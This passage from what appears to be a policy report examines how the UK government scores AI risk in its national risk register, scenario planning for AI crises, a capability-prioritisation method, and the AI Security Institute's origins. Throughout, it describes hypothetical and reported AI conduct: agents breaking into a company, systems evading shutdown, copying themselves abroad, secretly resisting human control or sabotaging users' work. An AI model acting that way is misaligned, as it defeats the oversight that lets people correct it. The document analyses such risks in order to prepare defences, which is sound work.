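Panels of outside specialists, each with an independent chair, then challenge the department's work. They look for missing evidence and for impact scores that are inconsistent with each other. Officials also rate their confidence in each score. In the register's individual entries, lines extending from the plotted point show how far off it might be.

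Finally, officials plot the risks on a matrix of likelihood against impact. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government gives a pandemic 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which makes it one of the gravest risks.

The death bands grow about fivefold at each step, but the scale stops at a score of 5. An accident that killed 1,001 people would score 5, and so would the extinction of humanity. If the bands continued at the same rate, an event that killed everyone in Britain would score 11. The cap matters little when planners compare floods with train crashes, but it hides most of what distinguishes an existential risk from other disasters.

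### What a place on the matrix brings

Most of the benefits of scoring a risk are administrative. A scored risk has a department that must plan for it and a written scenario to plan against. Officials combine the scenarios into planning assumptions, then use these in the National Capabilities Assessment to check what the government could do in a crisis. England's 38 local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services, councils and other responders, use the NSRA to prepare for risks in their areas.

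The government does more to prepare for the most serious risks. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, it reports that the Cabinet Office and the lead departments have revised the governance of each catastrophic risk. The Cabinet Office is also setting up independent panels to scrutinise plans for crises that would affect the whole system of government. To prepare for a pandemic, the government ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest national exercise of its kind in British history. It took three main days and involved ministries, the devolved governments and local responders. Its early findings went into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026.

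This gives officials a reason to keep working on a danger after ministers lose interest, though it doesn't guarantee money or competence. AI policy lacked such a reason for most of the time between Sunak's summit and Burnham's warning.

### Why AI counts as a chronic risk

The distinction depends on the kind of response a risk requires. A fire or a terrorist attack needs emergency action, while governments deal with chronic risks, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, mainly by changing policy. Officials took chronic risks out of the NSRA after the 2020 register, reasoning that percentages and impact scores work poorly for problems with no clear start or end.

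The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, warned after the 2023 register that these risks now needed a proper assessment that looked 15 to 25 years ahead and included extreme risks. The government responded with the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks in seven groups, including AI. Officials gathered evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another, but they gave no probabilities.

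The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a four-page entry on AI. The entry concentrates on frontier AI and acknowledges that progress could outpace safety measures. It covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, child abuse images, job losses, unequal access and energy use, and discusses employment and an arms race between countries as longer-term uncertainties. It does not mention loss of control over AI. The entry links AI to two acute risks, cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In both, a human attacker uses AI as a tool.

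That is an odd omission for July 2025. In February, Kyle, whose department was responsible for AI policy, had told the Munich conference that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. In October, the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, said in his annual threat update that MI5 needed to scope out risks from autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as the House of Lords Library records. He added that he was not forecasting Hollywood film plots.

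The government has defended the classification. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026) responded to a question about whether the next register would include loss of control. He said the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology department had its own AI risk register, which did include loss-of-control scenarios. That register was separate from the process that planners across government use. Burnham dissolved the technology department five months after Jarvis's answer.

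The 2026 register still lists AI as a chronic risk, not an acute one. Its new entries include failures of digital systems, disruption of data centres and other data infrastructure, cyber attacks on water supplies, and interference in democracy. Departments that own acute risks must now also show how chronic risks, including AI, make them worse, so AI affects the scores of other risks, but only as an aggravating factor. An assessor updating the cyber attack entry, for example, has to consider that AI can launch attacks faster and let less skilled people carry them out.

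There are reasonable arguments for this arrangement. People might lose control of AI gradually, by handing over one decision after another, and an emergency plan would be useless against that. No civil contingency plan would help after human extinction either. The government also prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity, so some of its existing plans would help whatever the cause.

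But the government could put AI on both lists. It already treats climate change as chronic and floods and heatwaves as acute. It could likewise leave AI's long-term pressures in the chronic analysis and add a sudden loss of control to the NSRA. Shared plans would also help less in a loss of control than after a storm. Emergency workers can restore the power once a storm has passed, but an AI system that people could not switch off might cut it again.

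Ministers have already begun to prepare for a sudden event. In September, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build a capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He said standard security measures would almost certainly have prevented the summer's break-ins, but that AI could become a significant risk to national security if it advanced faster than the means to control it. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident with AI agents could unfold more quickly and widely than the ones governments are designed to handle, which fits the description of an acute risk.

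Officials could change the classification quickly, because they now update the NSRA on a rolling basis and can add a risk when the evidence changes. Burnham told MPs in November that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The government updates the Chronic Risks Analysis less often and plans a new edition before the end of this Parliament, which can last until 2029.

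### The time horizon and the likelihood floor

Some researchers think AI is missing from the NSRA for a more technical reason. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. They argue that these limits exclude the kind of novel, uncertain risk that advanced AI poses. Their evidence for the limits dates from 2018 and 2021.

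The two-year horizon no longer applies to every risk, as it did in the 2020 register. Since 2023, assessors have used it only for malicious risks and have looked five years ahead for the rest. It is harder to check whether the NSRA sets a minimum likelihood, because the assessment is classified. Neither the government's published 2025 account of the method nor the 2026 guide gives one, and the lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2%. Assessors discard highly unlikely versions of each scenario, which may have a similar effect, but the public documents give no threshold for this.

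Even if the classified version still uses the old minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.005% over five years, that would exclude AI only if assessors thought the danger extremely remote. An estimate of 0.01% a year for a loss-of-control disaster, which is sceptical by the standards of this debate, would still be ten times the minimum. The decision to treat AI as a chronic risk explains its absence much better.

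The horizon is still a problem because it leaves out later risks, even those that take years to prepare for. Suppose assessors in 2026 were confident that no AI system could escape human control before 2033 but thought it quite likely soon afterwards. They would have to give the risk the lowest likelihood score. If the country needed seven years to prepare, the score would rise too late to be useful.

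### How disagreement moves the score

Suppose the Cabinet Office added a loss-of-control disaster to the NSRA, and the experts it consulted gave estimates of its likelihood ranging from 0.01% to 2% a year. If the annual chance p stays the same, the chance of at least one such disaster in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2% a year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

| Annual chance | Chance in five years | Score | Chance in two years | Score |
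|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1 | 0.02% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2 | 0.2% (just under) | 1 |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 3 | 1% (just under) | 2 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 3 | 2% | 3 |
| 2% | 9.6% | 4 | 4% | 3 |

An AI disaster would score 5 for impact under every estimate, since it would kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds. Its likelihood score would depend only on which expert the department believed. The lowest estimate would put the disaster at the far left of the matrix's top row, where the 2025 register put a civil nuclear accident. The highest would put it in the same square as a pandemic.

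The score depends on how officials average the experts' estimates. The ordinary average of 0.01% and 2% is about 1% a year, which gives a score of 3. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which stops one high number from dominating. Here it is about 0.14% a year, or 0.7% over five years, which gives a score of 2. Officials could show the whole range with one of the register's uncertainty lines, but it would cross four of the five columns.

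Officials would also have to decide whether a loss of control is malicious. The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out an attack, although no person had told them to target that company. Officials might treat such an attack as an accident and use the five-year period, or as malicious and use the two-year period. This choice alone changes the score in three of the table's five rows.

The experts might also be judging different events. Someone who thinks extinction highly unlikely would leave it out of the reasonable worst-case scenario and describe a smaller, more likely disaster, perhaps a swarm of AI agents that disables hospitals and payment systems for a month. A sceptic and a pessimist could therefore give similar percentages for very different scenarios.

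### What forecasters have estimated

Real estimates vary at least as widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 people. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions, and most of the others were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. The participants exchanged arguments for months and could win money for persuasive ones.

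The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

Spreading these figures evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 allows a comparison with the NSRA's bands. The specialists' 12% becomes about 0.8% in any five years, which scores 2, while the superforecasters' 2.1% becomes about 0.14%, which scores 1. Both groups' estimates for extinction score 1, though the specialists' is almost at the upper edge of that band. This method is crude, since few people think the risk was as high in 2022 as it would be once AI outperformed humans.

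The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and the specialists about 9%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. This weakens the case for relying on the superforecasters' record, though it does not show that either group was wrong about extinction, because a system that excels at mathematics may still be easy to control.

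A larger survey shows another weakness in such numbers. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. When asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, respondents gave a median answer of 5%. When the question covered only cases where humans' inability to control AI caused that outcome, the median was 10%. The second event is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, but the gap suggests that many of them had no settled estimate and that wording could double the result.

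Christiano's roughly even odds of a takeover are far higher, but they assume that developers build as fast as they can, so assessors would also have to estimate how fast developers will actually go. If he meant even odds over ten years of unrestrained development, the chance in the first five years would be about 29% at a constant rate, enough for a likelihood score of 5. Serious people's estimates for AI therefore range from the lowest likelihood score to the highest. AISI's directors, who have seen more unreleased models than most of these people, warned Burnham without giving a percentage.

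### The wrong pandemic

Critics faulted the NSRA's method well before anyone proposed using it for AI. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee chaired by James Arbuthnot, a former Conservative defence minister, judged that the British system was poor at assessing and addressing future threats. The committee thought the assessment's two-year horizon was too short and its secrecy unnecessary. It argued that ranking risks by likelihood draws attention away from rare disasters, and wanted officials to give more weight to the country's vulnerability. It also proposed a Chief Risk Officer for government.

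The government acted on several of these points. It lengthened the time horizon for accidents and natural hazards to five years and brought in more outside experts. It also based the 2023 register directly on the NSRA, so that outsiders could see most of the scores. But it kept likelihood as one axis of the matrix.

The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method for the Cabinet Office and published its lessons in 2023. It recommended using several scenarios for each risk instead of one, and paying more attention to how one disaster sets off another. Like the Lords, it wanted decisions to depend more on impact and preparedness than on likelihood. Since then, the government has used more than one scenario for some risks. The 2025 register, for example, has separate entries for coastal, river and surface-water flooding. The government still uses the reasonable worst case as its basic unit.

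Covid-19 had already shown the problem with relying on a single scenario. The register ranked pandemic influenza as the country's gravest risk for more than a decade. In the 2017 edition, officials planned for a flu pandemic that might kill up to 750,000 people. They listed new infectious diseases separately and expected an outbreak of one to kill up to 100 people. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

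The government later explained that a plan for influenza should work for most diseases that spread through the air. This was partly reasonable, since both require hospital beds and protective equipment. But officials had planned mainly to cope with a flu they did not expect to stop. They had no system ready for mass testing and tracing, and, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, they had not allowed for a disease that people without symptoms could pass on.

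The public inquiry into Covid-19, under the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report in July 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised planners for relying on one scenario and for concentrating on coping with a disease's effects instead of preventing its spread. It also found that assessors had neglected long-term risks, the effects on vulnerable people and how disasters combine. Hallett recommended that the government move away from single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

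The government has widened its pandemic planning to cover all five routes by which diseases spread, but reforming the whole method is taking longer. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office was still reviewing how to include multiple scenarios. It will start applying the lessons in 2027, about three years after Hallett's report.

The influenza plan matters for AI because it left officials badly prepared for the pandemic that came, even though they had scored the risk highly and knew that a pandemic was likely and would be terrible. If they added AI to the NSRA with one scenario modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, departments might prepare for an easily detected cyber attack that engineers could trace to a company's servers. They could then be unready for a system that copied itself abroad and avoided detection, or for one that people depended on too heavily to switch off.

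### The case for keeping likelihood scores

If estimates for AI are this unreliable, the government could stop using them. Mengesha and colleagues come close to recommending this. They would plan for a varied set of scenarios without weighting them by probability, though they note that a government could add weights afterwards.

The main argument for likelihood scores is that the government cannot prepare fully for everything. An asteroid impact, a supervolcano and a war between nuclear powers could all kill enormous numbers of people. If officials ranked risks by impact alone, they would give these the same priority as a pandemic, although a pandemic is far more likely than an asteroid impact in the next five years. Planners would then have to choose some other way, perhaps by which danger had the best advocates.

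A published estimate is also easier to challenge than an unstated one. A minister who spends £500 million on flood defences and £5 million on containing AI has made a judgement about the two risks, even if nobody has written it down. When the register includes a score, outside experts can ask where it came from, and officials can revise it after an incident. AI is on the chronic list and has no such score, so nobody has to argue over one, including people who think the danger is exaggerated.

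Placing a risk in a band also takes less precision than it might seem. Assessors choose between ranges whose upper limit is about five times the lower limit, so they don't have to decide between 1.3% and 1.4%. They have enough records of familiar risks, such as storms and industrial accidents, to do this fairly well. Discarding the scores for 95 risks and scenarios because scoring works badly for one more would make little sense.

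Even a very uncertain estimate of AI risk can settle some decisions. If a loss-of-control disaster would cost the country £100 billion, the expected loss is £10 million a year at an annual probability of 0.01%, and £2 billion a year at 2%. A small team that knew how to find and shut down a runaway system could be worth its cost at either probability, if it removed a good part of the risk. Officials would need a probability nearer 2% to justify a programme costing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, unless they also counted the possibility that the disaster would be permanent. There is no obvious way to express that possibility in pounds, and the NSRA's impact scale stops at 1,000 deaths.

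## Planning when nobody can agree on the probability

Under the NSRA, officials estimate how likely a disaster is and then decide how much to prepare for it. Mengesha and colleagues call this "predict-then-act". This approach works badly when experts' estimates span the whole scale. Since the early 2000s, analysts have developed an alternative called decision-making under deep uncertainty, in which planners look for measures that would help in many possible futures instead of asking which future is most likely.

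Planners who cannot agree on a probability first write down a wide range of futures, including some that most experts doubt, and test each measure in every one. They adopt the measures that help in many futures, add cheap protection against the worst, and postpone expensive commitments where they can. They also agree in advance on measurable warning signs, called signposts, that would lead them to reconsider the plan.

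The approach works because a government can often find gaps in its preparations without knowing how likely a threat is. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased frontier model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Nobody can say how likely that is, but officials can still ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it would consult and what power it would have to make the cloud company switch the machines off. If nobody can answer, the government has found a gap.

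### How the Dutch plan for floods

Mengesha and colleagues cite Dutch flood planning as one precedent. Much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and a storm in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people there. Planners cannot know how far the sea will rise by 2100, because that depends on future emissions and how quickly the Antarctic ice melts. They work with four scenarios, which combine slow or fast climate change with growth or decline in the population and economy, and do not rely on any single one.

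For each measure, the planners work out the conditions in which it would stop being good enough. Suppose a storm barrier copes until the sea has risen by half a metre, which could happen in 2060 or after 2100. The planners need to know how long a replacement would take to build, and to start that long before the sea reaches the limit, but they don't have to settle the date. In the meantime they favour measures they can scale up, such as adding dredged sand to the coast every year. Experts watch the measurements for signs of change, and the government reviews its main strategies every six years.

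AI planners can copy the reasoning more easily than the monitoring. Everyone accepts a tide gauge reading, and the sea rises by millimetres a year, so a signpost can give decades of notice. Nobody has a comparable gauge for an AI system's ability to escape control. AISI warns that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only once it has begun, so planners could have very little notice.

### The government's five worlds

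The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and departments on scientific evidence, has made the British government's main attempt to describe the range of AI futures. It wrote its first scenarios for the 2023 summit, and an early version appeared that October in the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI*. The experts consulted for that paper gave dates for the first AGI ranging from 2025 to 2070, or said it would never arrive. GO-Science published the full version, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), eighteen months later.

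The team chose five factors that were both important and hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Taking two extremes for each factor gave 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13 by removing the implausible and contradictory ones, and experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

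In one of GO-Science's five scenarios, unpredictable open-source agents caused accidents and helped criminals. In three others, a few technology companies automated large numbers of jobs, many moderately capable systems overwhelmed the authorities, or progress disappointed investors. In the fifth, a system too general for anyone to test fully had spread through the economy. GO-Science left out largely benign futures because most of its experts thought good outcomes would require government action, and the scenarios included none. It identified three "low regret" areas for policy: reducing bias, teaching AI skills and working with other countries, of which only the last has much to do with loss of control.

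In June 2026, GO-Science replaced these scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030*. It worked with AISI and the technology department, made job losses a sixth factor, and scored each factor from 1 to 5. A high security score means people can control AI systems and limit their misuse. Even a capability score of 1 means AI well ahead of the systems of early 2026.

| World | Capability | Security | Cooperation | Position in 2030 |
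|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 3 | Progress has slowed. Agents sometimes delete files or surprise their operators, but do limited damage. |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 2 | Freely available models nearly match the best. Operators occasionally lose control of systems that gather resources and evade shutdown. |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 5 | AI can do most remote work, but people still supervise it. After dangerous incidents, allies have agreed safety standards. |
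| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 1 | Two American companies dominate. Their systems are mostly safe, but unemployment has reached recession levels. |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 1 | AI outperforms experts at virtually every mental task. The leading system secretly resists human control and runs critical systems. |

In Open Frontier, rogue systems evade shutdown even though AI progress has slowed, so GO-Science treats loss of control as possible without superintelligence. In Transformation Economy, people overrule AI less and less often and gradually lose influence. Extinction barely features in the scenarios, though GO-Science mentions an existential threat as the most extreme case in its outlook to 2040 for Take-Off.

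Official views became more pessimistic after the 2023 paper, which emphasised experts' doubts about an existential threat. In 2026 GO-Science listed "potentially even existential harms, without government intervention" among its key findings and cut the safety score of its most advanced scenario from 4 to 1.

GO-Science gives no likelihoods and again leaves out British policy, so that departments can test their own plans against each scenario. It generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, but acknowledges that law or public distrust could prevent this. The scenarios describe conditions in 2030 rather than particular crises, which is a larger limitation for emergency planning. GO-Science asks policy teams to work out what they should monitor and where their plans would fail.

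### What the government has tested

The Cabinet Office starts with the government's response capabilities, meaning what it can do in a crisis, such as evacuating a town or shutting down a data centre. According to the Cabinet Office, the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, which draws on the NSRA's worst cases, covered all 23 of these capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated red team challenged the findings, with support from GO-Science. The government says it is now dealing with the weaknesses the assessment found across the system.

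The assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot check how well it went. The Cabinet Office's description of it does not list the 23 capabilities or mention AI. Since the NSRA has no scenario for a sudden AI disaster, officials probably had no AI worst case to test against, although the red team could have raised one. A separate assessment of local resilience forums has covered risks including cyber attacks, telecoms failures and power cuts. Preparations for these would help in some AI emergencies, but the government could do well in both assessments without knowing how to isolate a model running in several countries.

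Mengesha and colleagues call the national assessment the only current British route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis. In September, after they had finished their paper, Narayan announced the programme for incidents involving AI agents, so that is no longer quite true. Their main criticism still applies. GO-Science has scenarios but no list of what government must be able to do, and the Cabinet Office has a list of capabilities but no AI scenarios to test them against.

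### From scenarios to capabilities

In the paper, five researchers at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, one of them also at the University of Oxford, propose a way to join the two. They build a library of AI crises, rate each response capability against each crisis, and use rules to turn the ratings into priorities.

They sort the crises into four threat classes and define three yes-or-no axes for each.

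| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors hold the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has recursive self-improvement taken place? |
| Concentration of power | Did somebody intend the outcome? Was the user authorised? Did the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biological threats | Did somebody intend the outcome? Was the user authorised? Do only a few actors hold the AI? |
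| AI and cyber attacks | Did somebody intend the outcome? Do only a few actors hold the AI? Did the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no axes give eight combinations for each of the four classes, or 32 slots in all. The library contains 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers). Where several scenarios fit one slot, the researchers take the most severe. They use a grid because planners who collect scenarios without one tend to collect those already on their minds. In the 2000s, for example, American officials derived their list of emergency capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism.

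The researchers list 65 capabilities, each defined as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model or cutting off computing power. A rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates. Does the scenario create a need for this capability? Could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation? Would the response fail without it because nothing could realistically replace it?

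The rater then scores the capability from 1 to 3 for effectiveness (E) and for externalities (X), meaning the harm the measure itself does. An X of 1 means the measure requires only money and effort, while a 3 means it does damage that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the danger. Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for an existential one.

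Timing affects these scores because officials can usually contain a system more easily in its first hour than in its second week, though in the first hour they may not yet know that anything is wrong. Raters therefore step through the scenario and stop at the first moment when the measure is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the measure could still reach its target. They score effectiveness and side effects as of that moment.

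A government can then apply whichever rule suits its aims. A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

| Rule | The capability passes in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it is needed, E is at least 2 and X is at most 2 |
| Decisive-only | E is 3 and X is at most 2 |
| Do-no-harm | E is at least 2 and X is 1 |
| Load-bearing | it has no substitute and E is at least 2 |
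| Worst-case | it has no substitute, E is at least 2 and S is 3 |

### A matrix small enough to work by hand

Suppose a government has four scenarios and is considering three measures: a standing crisis team with contacts at the AI companies, offline backups for public services, and the ability to cut off data centres. The ratings below are invented. "Vital" means the measure has no substitute, and a dash means the scenario creates no need for it.

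| Scenario | Crisis team | Offline backups | Data-centre cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to disable hospital computers (S = 1) | E2, X1 | E3, X1, vital | – |
| Extremists use AI to design a pathogen (S = 2) | E2, X1 | – | – |
| Runaway agents spread through commercial cloud services (S = 2) | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E3, X3, vital |
| A superintelligent system begins to resist shutdown (S = 3) | E1, X1 | E1, X1 | E2, X2, vital |
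| No-regret score | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Worst-case score | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Under the no-regret rule, the crisis team passes in the first three scenarios and fails in the fourth, where the system acts faster than the team can. The data-centre cut-off passes only in the fourth, where everyone is in danger and the side effects therefore count for less. The first two scenarios do not call for it, and in the third it would shut down banks and clinics abroad that the agents had not threatened, which gives it an X of 3.

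Only the fourth scenario counts under the worst-case rule, so the rule favours the cut-off, which came last under the other rule. The worst-case rule also sets no limit on side effects, so the cut-off would keep its score even with an X of 3. Ministers who relied on this rule alone could adopt an emergency measure that would do enormous harm if somebody used it by mistake.

### What the pilot found

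The researchers tested their method on only 13 of the 65 capabilities and did the rating themselves, with at most two raters per capability. Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions would decisively change the course of events in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use, the highest figure under that rule.

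Loss-of-control scenarios looked especially demanding. In some of them, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, and the researchers conclude that a government missing any one of those 12 would fail. They put the gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber attacks. Four capabilities were needed only in existential scenarios: containing computing power, models, AI already in use, and infrastructure.

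None of this can support a spending decision. Most of the matrix is empty, and the ratings are a small team's guesses about events that have never happened. The researchers say they consider the ranking tentative. The figure of 12 out of 13 depends on a broad definition of "necessary", which let raters include a capability if other necessary measures relied on it. The claim that one gap ruins the whole response follows from that definition rather than from anything observed in an exercise, and in a real crisis partial containment might still save many lives. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, so they do not measure what Britain can do.

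The advice on coordination is easier to accept because it would be sensible even if the numbers were wrong. The researchers recommend that governments choose a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and check that they have working contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. Both steps cost little and would also help in a crisis that turned out to be an ordinary cyber attack.

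### Do the probabilities come back?

One objection to leaving out probabilities is that Mengesha and colleagues still weight their scenarios by choosing which ones to include. If the four scenarios in the small matrix count equally, the superintelligent system has a weight of a quarter. Suppose a colleague who worries about superintelligence splits that scenario into five versions with identical ratings. There are now eight scenarios, and the no-regret scores become 3 of 8 for the crisis team, 2 of 8 for the backups and 5 of 8 for the cut-off. The cut-off now ranks first, although the ratings have not changed.

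The researchers acknowledge that the mix of scenarios in the library acts as an implicit weighting, and that explicit weights would bring back the problem of prediction. They chose four classes of similar size, which gave loss of control about a quarter of the total weight. When several scenarios fitted a slot, they favoured severe ones.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted GO-Science's 2026 scenarios to test health policy. It assumed AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That may have been sensible, but it gave no weight to Slow Burn and Open Frontier. If AI progress stalls, the department will not have tested its plans for that outcome.

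Other teams use different sets of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, sets out four. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has five, arranged by how fast AI progresses and how few organisations control it. A government that started from either set might prioritise different measures.

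In their defence, Mengesha and colleagues say that declared axes at least let critics see the bias and try other axes. That is a real advantage over a handful of scenarios thought up by a committee. They also found that most of their rules gave nearly the same ranking, and suggest that a government could therefore act before it had agreed on likelihoods. But all the rules used one library, so this agreement is weak evidence of what a different library would produce. They also compared their scenarios with GO-Science's five worlds and found that each scenario could occur in at least two of them. The scenarios fit Take-Off much better than Slow Burn, so a reader who expects slow progress has reason to discount the results.

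A better answer is to bring the probabilities back openly and test how much they affect the choice. If the superintelligent system in the small matrix has a probability of w, and the other three scenarios share the rest equally, the crisis team scores 1 − w and the cut-off scores w. The cut-off therefore comes first only if w is more than a half. An expert who puts w at 5% and one who puts it at 40% would both set up the crisis team first. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed a method called Robust Decision Making to find thresholds like this. Experts then only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below the threshold.

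This approach is less helpful for deciding on expensive measures. The scores rank capabilities but do not show how much to spend on each, as the researchers acknowledge. A crisis team is cheap enough to be worth setting up whatever the probability of a catastrophe. Equipping the state to cut off data centres safely could cost a great deal, and ministers who fund it have judged the danger large enough to justify the expense, whether or not they state a probability.

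### Waiting for a trigger

Ministers can put off part of that judgement with an if-then commitment, a promise to take a prepared action if somebody detects a particular danger. For example, an AI developer might promise that if its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until stronger safeguards are in place. The developer does not have to predict when a model will gain that ability. Several frontier developers have adopted such commitments, and the idea was originally proposed for governments too. A government could decide in advance which test result would make it tighten security at data centres, and who would give the order.

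The arrangement depends on people agreeing that the "if" condition has been met. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. A company that would lose money by stopping has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result in its own favour. Its rivals may not stop either. The researchers say Anthropic's current safety policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its competitors. Thresholds based on AGI would be even worse, because experts do not agree on what AGI is. Partly for that reason, GO-Science advises policymakers not to fixate on it.

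Uncertainty about a threshold can undermine cooperation even among people acting in good faith. In a laboratory game published in 2014, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked groups of players to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. Groups often avoided the disaster when they knew fairly precisely how much they had to contribute, but they usually contributed too little when the threshold was very uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg had climate change in mind, but AI companies and governments face a similar temptation to assume that the dangerous point is further away than it may be.

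The same problem affects the signposts in decision-making under deep uncertainty. Mengesha and colleagues don't resolve it, because their method identifies what a government should be able to do but not when it should invest in doing it. A government could reduce the disputes by naming an independent body to judge whether a threshold has been crossed, and by attaching cheap actions to early warning signs and costly ones to later signs. It would still have to allow time to prepare, as Dutch planners do when they begin replacing a barrier well before the sea reaches the barrier's limit. For AI, that would mean setting the threshold far below the point of danger, where sceptics can fairly say that nothing has gone wrong yet.

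## The AI Security Institute: how government learns what the models can do

Thresholds and signposts are useful only if somebody can tell when a model has reached them. In Britain that job falls mainly to the AI Security Institute, which provides most of the state's operational capacity, in Moore's sense, for dealing with AGI. Its scientists can now measure a good deal, but AI companies still decide whether to give them access to models.

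### From taskforce to institute

The government employed almost nobody with experience of frontier AI when Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth in June 2023. That September, Hogarth reported finding only one such researcher in the technology department. His budget of £100 million was roughly ten times that of the equivalent American institute, and he recruited from the AI companies, according to PulseHub's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025), an article on a Russian website. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its publications, lists 23 researchers who joined the new body between October 2023 and February 2024, along with leaders from DeepMind and the University of Oxford. By May it had more than 30 technical staff and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies. Jade Leung, formerly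 of OpenAI, became chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, became chief scientist.

Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent institute at the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", which requires scientists rather than a licensing authority. Eastern Eye recalls that critics expected the institute to slow innovation or repeat the companies' own work. But until then only the companies had tested their models for these dangers, and they had a commercial reason to release them quickly.

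Kyle's renaming of the institute in February 2025 changed its work less than the new name suggested. The change excluded bias and freedom of speech from its remit and added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to the technology department's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Loss of control stayed in the remit. In a letter to the Commons science committee, Kyle cited a warning that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

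Over the next year AISI continued to work on existential risk, despite fears that "security" meant an end to that work. It published a test of whether models can copy themselves and several studies of how to catch an AI system that sabotages its users' work. By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, had £27 million from the institute and its partners and had chosen its first 60 projects.

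The technology department announced an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth on the same day it announced the institute's new name. It wanted investment from the company while its own scientists were supposed to scrutinise the company's most dangerous products.

### Staff, money and place in government

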